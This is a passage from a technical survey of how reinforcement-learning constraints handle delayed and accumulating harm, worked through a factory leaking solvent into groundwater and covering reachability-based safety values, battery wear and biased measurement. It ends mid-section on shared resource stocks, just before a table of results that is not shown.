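The signed sum doesn't distinguish the last schedule from the first, although only the last crosses the damage threshold. The 480 clean days cancel the excess in this sum, but they don't reverse damage that began on day 139. The hard sum registers the burst, but it also grows without limit when the factory fills one order every four days, which is nearly as safe as a steady release. Neither sum depends on how close together the excesses are, although that spacing determines the peak of a fading stock.

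### Rules that the present or the future dictates

Economists encountered the opposite faults of discounted sums and long-run averages when they tried to rank development plans for infinitely many generations. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, represents a plan as an infinite list of utilities, one per generation, each between 0 and 1, and proposes two axioms for any rule that ranks such lists.

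The first condition forbids a dictatorship of the present. A rule is such a dictatorship if, whenever it ranks plan A above plan B, there is some generation beyond which changes to either plan cannot reverse the ranking. Every discounted sum has this fault. If A leads B by some margin, generations far enough in the future have so little combined weight that, because utilities have an upper limit, nothing that happens to them can make up the difference.

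The other axiom forbids a dictatorship of the future, in which changes to any finite number of generations never affect the ranking. A long-run average violates this axiom, because the effect of a finite change on the average shrinks to zero as the period grows.

Chichilnisky proves that a rule can satisfy both axioms by adding the two kinds of criterion together:

W = Σ_g w_g u_g + φ(u)

Here u_g is the utility of generation g, and the positive weights w_g have a finite sum. The term φ depends only on the long run. If a plan's utilities settle at some value, φ can be that value. She also proves that every continuous rule that satisfies the axioms has this form if the rate at which it trades one generation's utility for another's doesn't depend on how well off they are.

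Her example is an economy that needs trees. If people do not limit their cutting during an initial period, the forest dies out much later, and utility is zero from then on. For any discount factor, there are lengths of time for which the discounted sum favors destroying the forest. The mixed rule preserves it if the long-run term has enough weight.

Ng (2003), in *Appropriate discounting of future utilities*, replies that modest discounting is not a dictatorship if it reflects the chance that future people will never exist. He argues that people in the unimaginably distant future have almost no chance of existing, so their interests should have almost no weight now. Ng attributes Chichilnisky's conclusion to a mistake in handling infinity. He also rejects the mixed rule because it gives people in "year infinity" more weight than their chance of existing justifies.

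The same diagnosis applies to cost constraints when the cost per step has an upper limit. Suppose a factory's daily cost is at most 1, and with γ = 0.99 it has used only 20 of its discounted budget of 25 by day 299. Later releases can add at most 4.95 to the discounted total, so they can't violate the constraint. If the limit is instead on the long-run average, releases before any fixed day can't violate it.

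The remedy works less well for limiting accumulated harm. Suppose the factory has to meet both the discounted budget of 25 and an average limit of zero. It can release nothing for 138 days, then 1 unit a day for 1,000 days, and then stop. The discounted cost is 24.98 and the long-run mean is 0, but 1,000 units are in the ground. Adding the two measures, as in Chichilnisky's formula, and limiting the total would allow the same schedule. Her axioms prevent the result from depending only on the near term or only on the infinitely distant future, but they don't require much weight on the years between.

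A constraint can also use an undiscounted sum in cases where a ranking can't. Chichilnisky starts from the difficulty that equal weights for N generations, 1/N each, go to zero as N grows. Undiscounted sums avoid this but are often infinite, and a rule can't rank two plans that both have an infinite total. A constraint only has to separate acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, so it can reject any plan with an infinite total cost for exceeding the budget.

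Ng's objection is stronger against an average limit than against the mixed rule, since an average limit gives all its weight to a future that the factory will almost certainly not reach. But his argument supports discounting only for the chance that the people affected may cease to exist. Permanent solvent stays in the groundwater after the factory closes, so its later harm should not be discounted for the chance that the factory closes.

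## Constraints on the accumulated level of harm

The limits discussed so far cap releases, but the damage to the groundwater depends on how much solvent it holds. A level constraint caps that amount directly:

H_t ≤ H* for every t

For the agent to obey this constraint, its state has to include H_t. Tomorrow's level will be (1−δ)H_t + c_t, so the factory's controller can check today's release against

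c_t ≤ H* − (1−δ)H_t

### One constraint for permanent and fading harm

If the solvent is permanent, this limit is 100 − H_t, the same as what remains of a total budget of 100. If the solvent fades, the limit also includes the δH_t units that disappear during the day, so the allowance recovers only as fast as the groundwater does. At δ = 0.005, this limit permits full output for 138 days and then about 0.5 units a day, a schedule that a constant per-step limit ruled out.

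The table shows how much the factory can release in ten years under three constraints, each of which keeps the stock at or below 100:

| Fade rate δ | Total budget of 100 | Highest per-step limit that is safe forever | Level constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.002 | 100 | 730 | 819 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 1,825 | 1,894 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3,650 | 3,650 |

The level constraint always allows at least as much as the other two, because it forbids only the schedules that cross the threshold. It allows a leak that fading keeps at a harmless level, and it forbids a schedule in which the stock rises above the threshold before the factory pumps solvent out. Both cases were problems for a total budget.

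The level constraint can be enforced without knowing the fade rate δ. A controller that ignores fading applies the stricter rule c_t ≤ 100 − H_t, which is safe at any δ and still allows 0.4975 units a day in the long run at δ = 0.005. A per-step limit, in contrast, fails if the designer overestimates δ. The level constraint does require a reliable measurement of the stock and a known threshold, which designers often lack.

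It also leaves no reserve. A controller that uses its full allowance holds the stock at 100 from day 139 onward, so an accidental spill of 5 units would immediately push it over the threshold. Under a per-step limit of 0.5, the stock is only 50 on day 139 and 84 after a year.

### Harm already on its way

Suppose the solvent never breaks down and takes 30 days to seep down to the groundwater. If the factory releases 0.5 units a day, 15 units are on the way at any time after the first 30 days. If the controller waits until the groundwater holds 100 units before it stops the releases, the level will still rise to 115. To keep the level from exceeding 100, it has to stop them when the groundwater holds 85 units. This happens on day 200, when the factory has released 100 units in total.

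At 1 unit a day, 30 units are on the way and the factory has to stop at 70. The same reading of 80 units can therefore be safe for one factory and too late for another. The controller needs to know the amount in transit, P_t, and for permanent harm the constraint becomes

H_t + P_t ≤ H*

With a longer delay, the measured level gives no warning. If the factory buries 1 unit a day in drums that leak after 300 days, it has to stop on day 100, even though the groundwater will stay clean for another 200 days.

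When harm fades, the timing of arrivals matters too. At δ = 0.005, the groundwater loses 0.5 units a day when it holds 100, so a factory that has always released 0.5 units a day never has to stop. A factory that releases 1 unit a day has to cut back to 0.5 when the groundwater holds about 84 units, because the 30 units in transit will raise the level to 100, even after fading. In general, the state must list all 30 daily releases in transit, since an amount that arrives all at once raises the peak more than the same amount spread over a month.

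### States that can stay safe forever

The general way to account for future harm is to ask how bad things must eventually get. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, computes the states from which a system can avoid failure. Let ℓ(s) be a safety signal that is above zero when state s violates the constraint. For the factory, ℓ = H − 100. The safety value of a state is the lowest peak that any policy can achieve from there:

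V(s) = min over policies of max_{k≥0} ℓ(s_k), starting from s_0 = s

The persistently safe set contains every state with V(s) ≤ 0. From any other state, the signal will eventually rise above zero whatever the agent does. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) defines the value for the worst disturbance the environment can produce, such as wind acting on a drone. The survey's signal is zero in every state without a violation, so unlike the signed version, it doesn't show how close the state is to a violation.

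Without delays or leaks, the factory can stop the stock from rising by releasing nothing. The safety value is then H − 100, and every level up to 100 is persistently safe. If permanent solvent is in transit, the value is H + P − 100.

Now suppose the tank leaks b units a day and nobody can seal it. The policy with the lowest peak releases nothing, but the leak continues. If the solvent is permanent, the stock grows without limit and V is infinite in every state, including clean groundwater. The persistently safe set is therefore empty.

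If the solvent fades, the leak alone moves the stock toward b/δ, so

V(H) = max(H, b/δ) − H*

The set contains every level up to H* if b ≤ δH*, and is empty otherwise. At δ = 0.005, the factory can tolerate a leak of up to 0.5 units a day. With a leak of 0.05, the controller can still release 0.45 units a day when the stock is at the threshold.

For permanent harm, the set can also change with time. If the factory can seal the leak after 1,000 days, the largest safe level is 50 units on day 0 and rises by 0.05 a day until it reaches 100. A total budget likewise leaves the controller 50 units if the factory starts clean, but the set also gives the safe level for every later day and every other starting stock.

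Guaranteeing safety forever is a very strict requirement when accidents are random. Suppose a pipe has a 1% chance each day of spilling 1 unit, whatever the controller does. If spills are permanent, they will pass the threshold after about 28 years on average. At δ = 0.005, crossing the threshold from clean ground takes at least 139 spills in quick succession. This is extremely rare but certain to happen in an endless run. The persistently safe set is empty in both cases, although only the first is a practical danger. To distinguish them, the designer has to limit the probability of a violation over a finite period.

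### The safety Bellman equation and its discounted form

For a small system, a program can compute V at every point of a grid of states. Ganai and colleagues report that such methods work in practice for at most about six dimensions, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a factory has to track the stock and 30 days of releases, its state has 31 dimensions. Learned approximations have handled systems with more than 100 dimensions.

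Learning needs a rule that relates neighboring states, and the safety value satisfies one:

V(s) = max{ℓ(s), min_a V(s′)}

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The worst that must happen from here is either the signal now or the lowest peak achievable from the next state, whichever is higher. Unlike the ordinary Bellman update, this one doesn't shrink errors. If the current estimate is 1,000 in every state and no signal is that high, the right side also gives 1,000 everywhere, so the wrong estimate never changes.

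Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem by discounting. For a fixed policy, with V′ as the value of the next state, their equation reads

V = (1−γ)ℓ + γ max(ℓ, V′)

Each round of updates now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so ordinary learning methods apply. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value. But at any fixed γ below 1, later harm again counts for less.

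Suppose the signal is −1 for N steps and then +1 forever. At the violation, V = 1. One step earlier, V = −(1−γ) + γV′, which is the same as V + 1 = γ(V′ + 1). Each earlier step adds another factor of γ, so N steps before the violation

V = 2γ^N − 1

This is negative once γ^N falls below one half. At γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen counts as safe under the discounted value if it is 69 or more steps away, and at γ = 0.999 if it is 693 or more steps away. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second, one per step, covers 69 steps in 1.4 seconds.

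The distance also depends on the size of the violation. If the signal rises from −1 to only 0.1, the discounted value at γ = 0.99 does not reveal the violation from 10 or more steps away. Multiplying the signal by a positive constant doesn't help, because V scales by the same factor and keeps its sign. The discounted value is never above the true one, so it can only underestimate the danger.

For permanent solvent and an unavoidable leak of 0.05 units a day, the signal rises at every step, so the equation gives

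V(H) = H − 100 + 0.05γ/(1−γ)

No level is persistently safe, but the discounted value gives this answer only when γ is high enough:

| γ | Levels rated safe |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | up to 95.05 units |
| 0.999 | up to 50.05 units |
| 0.9999 | none |

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) shows that if the signal only records whether a state is safe, a discounted safety value can equal the probability of staying safe until the run ends, where the run has a 1−γ chance of ending after each step. At γ = 0.99, a state from which violation is certain after 300 steps has a safety value of 0.95, because the run has a 95% chance of ending first. Like a discounted budget, this measure is reasonable only if γ reflects a real chance of ending and later harm doesn't matter.

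The 2019 approach is still used. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), for example, builds on a discounted operator that matches the original problem only as γ approaches 1.

### Looking further ahead

Several methods from 2026 reduce or remove this error. *λ-Reachability* replaces the one-step update with a look-ahead of random length. The look-ahead continues after each step with probability λ (not the Lagrange multiplier), so at λ = 0.99 it covers 100 steps on average. The update takes the highest signal observed during the look-ahead. If the look-ahead covers n steps, the update also includes the current estimate for the final state with probability p^n, where p is a constant below 1.

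When p is below 1, errors shrink at every round, and the solution approaches the true safety value as λ approaches 1. The designer can therefore improve accuracy by raising λ toward 1 without making the updates unstable. At λ = 0, the equation is the same as the 2019 equation with p in place of γ.

At the tested setting of λ = p = 0.99, some of the discount error remains. For a signal that is −1 for N steps and then +1, solving the method's equation gives

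V = 2 × 0.99^N × (1 + 0.01N) − 1

which turns negative at 167 steps instead of 69. Raising λ to 0.999 with the same p would extend this to about 800 steps.

The researchers tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They first trained a walking policy and then learned its safety value from runs in which a disturbance pushed the robot toward danger. The table shows how often each method rated a state as safe when a violation followed later in the run. The last column shows a reference method that learns from the outcomes of complete runs, which designers often can't obtain.

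| Task | λ-reachability, λ = 0.99 | Discounted form | Learned from complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.2% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Slopes and stairs, simulated | 6.5% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
| Moving obstacles, simulated | 6.1% | 60.5% | 2.1% |
| Pushes, real robot | 20.3% | 45.2% | 19.9% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 30.5% | 72.2% | 23.2% |

In simulation, the method also gave 98% to nearly 100% of the warning time available before a violation, compared with 22% to 23% for the discounted form. Its advantage was smaller on the real robot, where a shorter look-ahead with λ = 0.5 did slightly better for pushes. The researchers suggest that noisy sensors make long predictions less reliable.

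The improvement is large, but discount error may not be its main cause. One-step updates also learn slowly, because each update passes information about a fall only one step back, and the researchers attribute the discounted form's poor results to this. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes. It also labels a robot as safe if it is still safe at the end of the run, so it can't reveal the later violations that slowly accumulating harm produces.

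### Discounting without changing the sign

The 2019 equation goes wrong because it averages negative signals from safe steps with the positive signal from a later violation. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid the average by discounting the signal itself. In the notation used here, for a fixed policy,

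V = max(ℓ, γV′)

which makes V the highest value of γ^k ℓ(s_k) along the run. Since γ^k is positive, it can shrink a violation but never turn it into safety. N steps before a violation of size 1, the value is γ^N, which is positive at any distance. The update still shrinks errors by a factor of γ.

El-Hajj and colleagues start from an existing value function with this property and add the update rule that makes it learnable. They note that an earlier discounted method, from Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues' *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, also shrinks errors but recovers the original set only approximately.

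The correct sign can be hard to detect, however. For clean groundwater and a permanent leak of 0.05 units a day, the value at γ = 0.99 is about 0.000000003 units. This is correctly positive, but a neural network would hardly distinguish it from zero. Every state that can stay safe forever also has a value of zero, because discounting shrinks even a constant signal of −1 toward zero as the delay grows, so the value no longer shows how much room is left. A designer who wants to detect late harm in practice still needs a γ close to 1.

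In one test, a simulated car moved at constant speed and could avoid a round obstacle only by steering. The boundary of the learned unsafe set closely matched an undiscounted reference solution, even though γ was only 0.95 per tenth of a second. The reference boundary settled early in the computation, so the test gives little evidence about violations far in the future. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether the neural-network version always converges. Their proof covers the exact update, and fitting a network after each update could reintroduce errors.

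Other methods preserve the sign or the set in different ways. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up a running cost along the path and proves that the sign of the result identifies the reachable states exactly. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward of β^τ if the agent arrives safely at a known base set after τ steps, where β is a discount factor. Later arrivals earn less, but the reward is still positive, so discounting doesn't change which states can succeed. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) treats safety as a yes-or-no property, which lets it work without an update that shrinks errors.

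### Working backward from an end date

If the run ends after a known number of steps K, no discounting is necessary. At the last step, the safety value is simply the current signal. Each earlier value then follows from the next one:

V_K(s) = ℓ(s)

V_k(s) = max{ℓ(s), min_a V_{k+1}(s′)}

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to systems too large for a grid. The method divides the run into time windows and trains a separate neural network for each, starting with the last. Before moving to an earlier window, it corrects the current network against simulated runs and freezes it so that later training can't change it. The method also accounts for the worst-case disturbance.

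The program finds the safest action by comparing the results of setting each control to its maximum and its minimum. This assumes that an extreme setting is safest, as it is in the factory, where the safest release is zero. The assumption may not hold for tasks that need finer control, such as handling objects.

In one test, two cars approached each other through a passage narrowed by a stranded vehicle. One had to give way early in an 8-second run for both to reach their goals. The new method succeeded in 99.7% of runs, while two competing methods succeeded in 2.5% and 3.5%. In a second test, a drone had to fly through a gate. The new method kept it safe for 4.8% of random starting states, compared with 0.6% for one of the two competitors from the first test and 0% for another method. For most of the remaining starting states, the drone could not be kept safe because gravity would soon push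 it past its speed limit.

Feng and colleagues also used the learned values to correct a poorly tuned race-car controller. In simulation, the corrected controller had no collisions on familiar or new tracks, while the original crashed in 56% of trials on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones. A small physical car completed ten laps without a collision using the corrected controller, compared with three collisions in the first lap using the original.

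These results are good evidence for dangers that develop within seconds. For accumulated harm, whether a level counts as safe depends on the end date. With a permanent leak of 0.05 units a day and a horizon of 365 days, the calculation correctly rates levels up to 81.75 units as safe for one year. But a controller that repeats the check every morning with a new one-year horizon can fill the ground to 81.75 units. After that, no action passes the check, and the leak takes the stock to the threshold a year later.

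### Reward capped by safety

A safety value only identifies dangerous states, so the agent still has to combine it with its reward. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* puts both into one value. Let g be a safety margin that is positive when the state is safe, and S the discounted safety value of the agent's own policy, with the same sign. Leaving out disturbances, the joint value of an action is

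Q = (1−γ)min(r, g) + γ min(r + Q′, S)

where r is the reward and Q′ is the best joint value from the next state. The second minimum prevents expected reward from raising the value above S. An agent therefore can't justify a predicted violation by the profit it would bring, which it sometimes can when harm only reduces the reward.

The cap could also make the agent give up reward unnecessarily when it is safe but has little margin. To avoid this, the researchers multiply g by a large constant. They prove that a large enough constant lets the agent learn the most rewarding safe policy, provided every state from which safety is possible leaves some positive margin. The factory doesn't meet this condition, because a stock of exactly 100 is allowed and has a margin of zero. A weaker result, which needs further assumptions, is that the lost reward goes to zero as the constant grows.

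In 11 simulated robot tasks with hostile disturbances, the method's average cost per episode was at most 0.03. Standard algorithms with Lagrange multipliers had costs of up to 153 on some tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they had to tune the constant by hand and that neural networks can violate the guarantee.

The safety part, S, still uses the 2019 equation, and a larger constant doesn't change its sign. The joint value therefore also tends to rate distant violations as safe. The tests were unlikely to expose this because eight of the 11 tasks used a speed limit, and excess speed doesn't accumulate.

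### Limits on the peak cost

A peak-cost constraint limits the highest cost in a run:

max_t c_t ≤ b

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the peak-cost constraint with runs that have a low total cost but one catastrophic violation. The constraint is a per-step limit if the cost measures the day's release, and a level constraint if it measures the stock.

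Their two experiments include one of each kind. In one, a simulated running robot incurs a cost when the torque on any joint exceeds 0.5. Since the agent chooses the torque directly, this is a per-step limit, and a program could enforce it by clipping each action. In the other, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost when it moves too far from the center. Its position depends on all the earlier pushes, so the agent has to brake before the cart reaches the limit.

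Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate the peak with the 2019 equation and set γ to 1 for episodes of fixed length. When outcomes are random, their formulation limits the expected peak, so the factory would still meet a limit of 100 if it tossed a coin to release either nothing or 200 units.

Algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier can also fail when the limit is on the expected peak. In an ordinary CMDP, under mild conditions, the best reward within the limit equals the tightest upper bound that any penalty weight gives. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that this equality can fail for peaks. In their example, one action gives a reward of 4 at zero cost and ends the run, while the other gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and lets the agent choose again. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.4 on the expected peak, an agent that chooses with the same probabilities at every step can earn at most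 25.7, but the tightest bound is 64.8.

The gap arises because repeating the costly action doesn't raise the peak. If the agent instead decided at the start to take the costly action forever with probability 0.8, and to end the run immediately otherwise, it would earn 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8 with the same expected peak. In this example, the gap disappears if the agent can remember one random choice. If every run had to keep its peak at or below 0.4, the agent could never take the costly action and could earn only 4.

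At each update, their own algorithm compares the constraint violation with a scaled measure of reward and improves whichever is worse, without using a Lagrange multiplier. They trained it with random changes in gravity so that it would also work when the real environment differed from the simulator. In tests with altered gravity, the cart's peak cost was zero, and the running robot stayed within its limit while collecting more reward than the competing methods.

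## Measuring harm that is delayed, hidden or shared

The constraints described so far use the true cost of each step or the true level of harm. Many controllers have only estimates of these values, receive them late, or share the stock with other controllers whose releases they don't observe.

### Battery wear

Batteries permanently lose capacity as they charge and discharge. This wear builds up, but it has no obvious cost per step because it depends on the depth of each complete cycle, which is the difference between the cycle's highest and lowest charge. Engineers usually identify cycles with the rainflow algorithm, which finds the points where the battery switches between charging and discharging, and pairs them up.

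A designer could record the wear from each cycle when the cycle closes. Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* that most steps then show no cost, and that the cost arrives long after the actions that caused it, which makes learning inefficient and unstable. A discounted budget would also give these late costs too little weight, as with the solvent in the leaking drums.

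Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, record the wear while the cycle is still developing. In their tests, a half-cycle of depth d, meaning one movement up or down, causes wear of

Φ(d) = w·e^{1.3d}

where w is a constant for the type of battery. Let x_t be the charge at step t and p the turning point at which the current movement began. The cost of one step is then the increase in wear:

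Φ(|x_{t+1} − p|) − Φ(|x_t − p|)

Suppose the battery charges from 20% to 60%, discharges to 40% and then charges to 90%. The steps in each part add up to these costs:

| Movement | Turning point p | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 20% | 0.68w |
| 60% to 40% | 60% | 0.30w |
| 40% to 60% | 40% | 0.30w |
| 60% to 90% | 20% | 0.80w |

When the charge rises past 60%, the small cycle between 60% and 40% is complete. The rest of the rise continues the larger one that began at 20%, so the controller has to store that level. Kwon and Zhu therefore add the charge at the last three turning points to the state. The total of 2.08w matches what the rainflow algorithm would give afterwards, from one half-cycle of 70% and two of 20%.

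Kwon and Zhu prove that the split is exact, but the totals agree only if the designer subtracts w from the wear of every half-cycle, as in the table. This is because Φ assigns wear of w even to a half-cycle of zero depth, and the per-step differences leave this amount out. Leaving it out can change which behavior looks better. With the original formula, one half-cycle of 50% causes less wear than two of 25% (1.92w against 2.77w), but with the per-step costs it causes more (0.92w against 0.77w).

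Second, three turning points are not always enough. If the charge goes from 10% to 90%, 30%, 70%, 40% and finally 100%, the controller drops the first two levels before it has to use them again, so it records 1.6% too little wear. Srinivasa and colleagues avoid this by keeping a list of all turning points from unfinished cycles.

In 60 days of tests with real electricity prices and grid signals, Kwon and Zhu compared their method with one that assigns the same average wear to every unit of energy. Their method earned a higher total reward on 44 days, and on 49 days when they doubled the cost of wear. Most of the gain came from lower wear. They subtracted wear from the reward instead of limiting it, but the same per-step costs could count against a total budget. These costs are never negative if the controller updates the turning point before computing them.

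### A substitute for wear

In January 2026, Srinivasa and colleagues applied the same per-step formula to two batteries that together had to follow a grid operator's requests. The agent divided each request between them. The researchers treat the formula only as a substitute for true wear, which they measured after each run with the rainflow algorithm and a different damage curve.

They compared the learned policy with two simple rules. One divides each request in proportion to the batteries' capacities, and the other picks the division with the lowest immediate substitute cost. Each cell below gives the total substitute cost, followed by the measured wear of both batteries combined:

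| Signal and capacities | Proportional rule | Lowest immediate cost | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 3 and 5 | 41.6; 0.31 | 28.4; 0.28 | 24.6; 0.35 |
| Artificial, 50 and 50 | 12.2; 0.26 | 11.3; 0.36 | 9.9; 0.10 |
| Recorded, 10 and 10 | 7.01; 0.0125 | 5.81; 0.0094 | 5.79; 0.0096 |
| Recorded, 100 and 100 | 7.03; 0.0151 | 6.84; 0.0087 | 6.82; 0.0068 |

The learned policy caused the least wear in eight of the nine cases with an artificial signal. With the recorded signal, it always caused less wear than the proportional rule. Compared with the other rule, it caused less wear in six of 11 cases, the same in four and slightly more in one. The researchers trained and tested it on the same recording, so these results don't show how it would handle a different recording.

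The cases that matter most for a constraint are those where cost and wear rank policies differently. In the first row, a cap of 25 on the substitute cost would allow only the learned policy, which causes the most wear. In seven of the nine artificial cases, the rule that minimizes immediate cost has a lower substitute cost than the proportional rule but causes more wear. A substitute can therefore be useful for training but unsuitable as the quantity to limit.

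### A small error every day

Suppose the factory's meter reads 0.05 units too low on every day with a release. The controller estimates the solvent in the ground by adding up the readings and subtracting what fades. The gap E_t between the true and the recorded level then grows like a stock of its own:

E_{t+1} = (1−δ)E_t + 0.05

If the solvent is permanent, the gap after t days is 0.05t, or 50 units after 1,000 days. If it fades, the gap never exceeds 0.05/δ, which is 10 units at δ = 0.005 and 25 at δ = 0.002.

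A controller that stops when the recorded level reaches 100 has by then released too much. For permanent solvent, the excess depends on the size of the daily release:

| True daily release | Recorded release | Record reaches 100 | True level at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | after about 105 days | 105 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | after about 222 days | 111 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | after 2,000 days | 200 |
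| 0.05 | 0 | never | rises without limit |

A fixed error is most dangerous when the contributions are small, because it hides a larger share of each one. Random errors matter much less because they partly cancel. If each daily reading is independently 0.05 units too high or too low with equal probability, the measured total after 1,000 days is typically off by 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6 units. For a long-running budget, a meter with large random errors can therefore be better than a precise one with a small bias.

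The designer can guard against bias by recording more than the meter shows. CASEL has a similar condition, that every ledger entry be an upper bound on expected harm. If the recorded release is 0.05 too high instead of too low, a factory that releases 0.5 units a day stops at 91 units, which loses 9 units of profit but keeps it safe.

Often no sensor measures wear directly. *Recent advances in data-driven methods for degradation modelling across applications* (Jarosz, Zagorowska and Baranowski, 2025) reviews the statistical models that engineers use to infer it from data. Some of these, such as Bayesian models, give a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate, so a controller that has to respect a limit can use the upper end of the range.

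### Cost predictions that are too low

Even if it can measure costs perfectly, a learning agent has to predict the costs that will follow an action. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) show why these predictions tend to be too low. An agent that is over its cost limit looks for the action with the lowest predicted cost, which is often one whose cost it has underestimated.

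Suppose two actions both lead to a future cost of 25, and the predicted cost of each is independently 5 too high or 5 too low with equal probability. Each prediction is right on average, but the lower of the two is 20 three times out of four and 30 otherwise, so it averages 22.5.

The Bellman update then passes the error on to earlier states. If every update adds an underestimate of 0.05, the total error approaches

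0.05(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.05γ/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.99, this is 4.95, or about a fifth of a budget of 25. Discounting limits the error much as fading does, with 1−γ in place of δ.

To test for this bias, Gao and colleagues compared the costs predicted by CPO and a Lagrangian algorithm with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low during training. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent recently visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It raises the extra cost when predictions are too low, lowers it when they are too high, and shrinks it to zero as training continues.

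In tests on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a cost limit of 25, MICE violated the limit less than the competing algorithms while earning similar rewards. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Each policy trained for 10 million steps, and the training was repeated six times. Replacing the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward. A constant of 5 also led to more violations than a constant of 3, so a larger margin in the predictions doesn't always make an agent safer.

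MICE corrects the prediction of a discounted sum, which gives late harm little weight even when predicted perfectly. The simulator also supplied exact costs at every step. For noisy costs, Gao and colleagues suggest identifying unsafe states by their expected total cost, which would reduce random errors by averaging them. But the agent would still underestimate costs if the meter always read too low.

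### An uncertain threshold

The designer may also not know exactly how much solvent the ground can take. Suppose the best estimate of the damage threshold is 100 units, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10. To keep the chance of damage at or below 1%, the designer has to set the cap 2.33 standard deviations below the estimate:

100 − 2.33 × 10 = 76.7

A 5% risk would allow 83.6 units, and a 0.1% risk would allow 69.1. If harm is permanent, the 1% cap costs the factory 23% of its lifetime profit. If harm fades at δ = 0.005, the cap lowers the steady release from 0.5 to 0.38 units a day.

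This risk doesn't grow with time, because the true threshold is either above 76.7 or below it. A factory that stays at the cap for 1,000 days runs the same 1% risk as one that stays there for a day.

But the risk does grow if the controller keeps raising the cap. A safe day at 76.7 units suggests that the threshold is higher, at least if damage would have been visible at once. The controller could then set a new cap that again carries a 1% risk, and repeat this after each safe day. After 69 such increases, the chance that it has crossed the threshold is about 50%. To keep the total risk at 1%, a designer has to set the cap once and leave it alone until there is evidence other than the factory's own safe days.

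### Measuring the true level from time to time

Errors in the record are easier to control than errors in the threshold, because someone can measure the level and correct the record. Suppose an inspector does this every 100 days with an error of at most 2 units, and the daily readings are still 0.05 too low. Between inspections, the gap can grow by at most 5 units, so

true level ≤ recorded level + 2 + 5

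A controller that keeps the recorded level at or below 93 units therefore keeps the true level at or below 100, however long the factory runs. Without inspections, permanent solvent would require a margin of 50 units for a lifetime of 1,000 days, and the whole 100-unit threshold for 2,000 days. The first inspection also helps reveal the bias. If the factory has released 0.5 units a day, the recorded level after 100 days is 45 units while the true level is 50, and the designer can recalibrate the meter.

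Inspections don't reduce uncertainty about the threshold itself. If the threshold has the error described above, the controller needs both margins and must keep the recorded level at or below 69.7.

An inspection can make the record less accurate if it misses harm in transit. In the earlier example, 15 units are still on their way to the groundwater. A controller that replaces its record with a groundwater sample will count those 15 units as unused allowance and release another 15.

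### A stock that several agents fill

Now suppose five factories release solvent into the same groundwater. If factory i stays within its own total budget D_i, then

H_t ≤ H_0 + D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + D_5

Five factories with budgets of 100 units each can all comply and still put 500 units in the ground. If harm is permanent and the ground starts clean, the budgets must add up to at most 100. Equal budgets of 20 are safe, but a factory with few orders leaves part of its budget unused while another may have to turn orders away.

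Per-step limits add up in the same way. At δ = 0.005, five factories that each release 0.5 units a day, the safe limit for one factory alone, pass the threshold on day 45. No single factory could prevent the damage even by closing, because the other four would still release 2 units a day.

A level constraint on the shared stock solves this only if the controllers don't each count the same remaining room as their own. If the limit is 100 units and the ground holds 99, each of five controllers can correctly conclude that adding one unit is safe, but together they raise the level to 104. One remedy is to let each controller use only a fifth of the remaining room. Old readings make the problem worse. Suppose each of five factories releases 1 unit of permanent solvent a day as long as the latest report shows at most 99 units. They stop at 100 units if the reports are current, but at 110 if the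 reports are two days old.

Experiments with AI agents show how easily identical controllers respond in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had language-model agents choose between two servers using a status report that was two rounds old. In one test, nine jobs remained, and the larger server could complete six of them and the smaller server two. In each of 24 groups based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose the larger server once they learned that it had recovered. These groups also knew that the recovery would last. The smaller server stood idle, and six jobs finished instead of eight. With two other models, giving each agent in a group a different number, without instructions for using it, spread the requests and increased completions. The loss here was unused capacity,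 but with a shared stock the same simultaneous response would cause an overshoot.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one of their four environments, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of computing tokens that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result:

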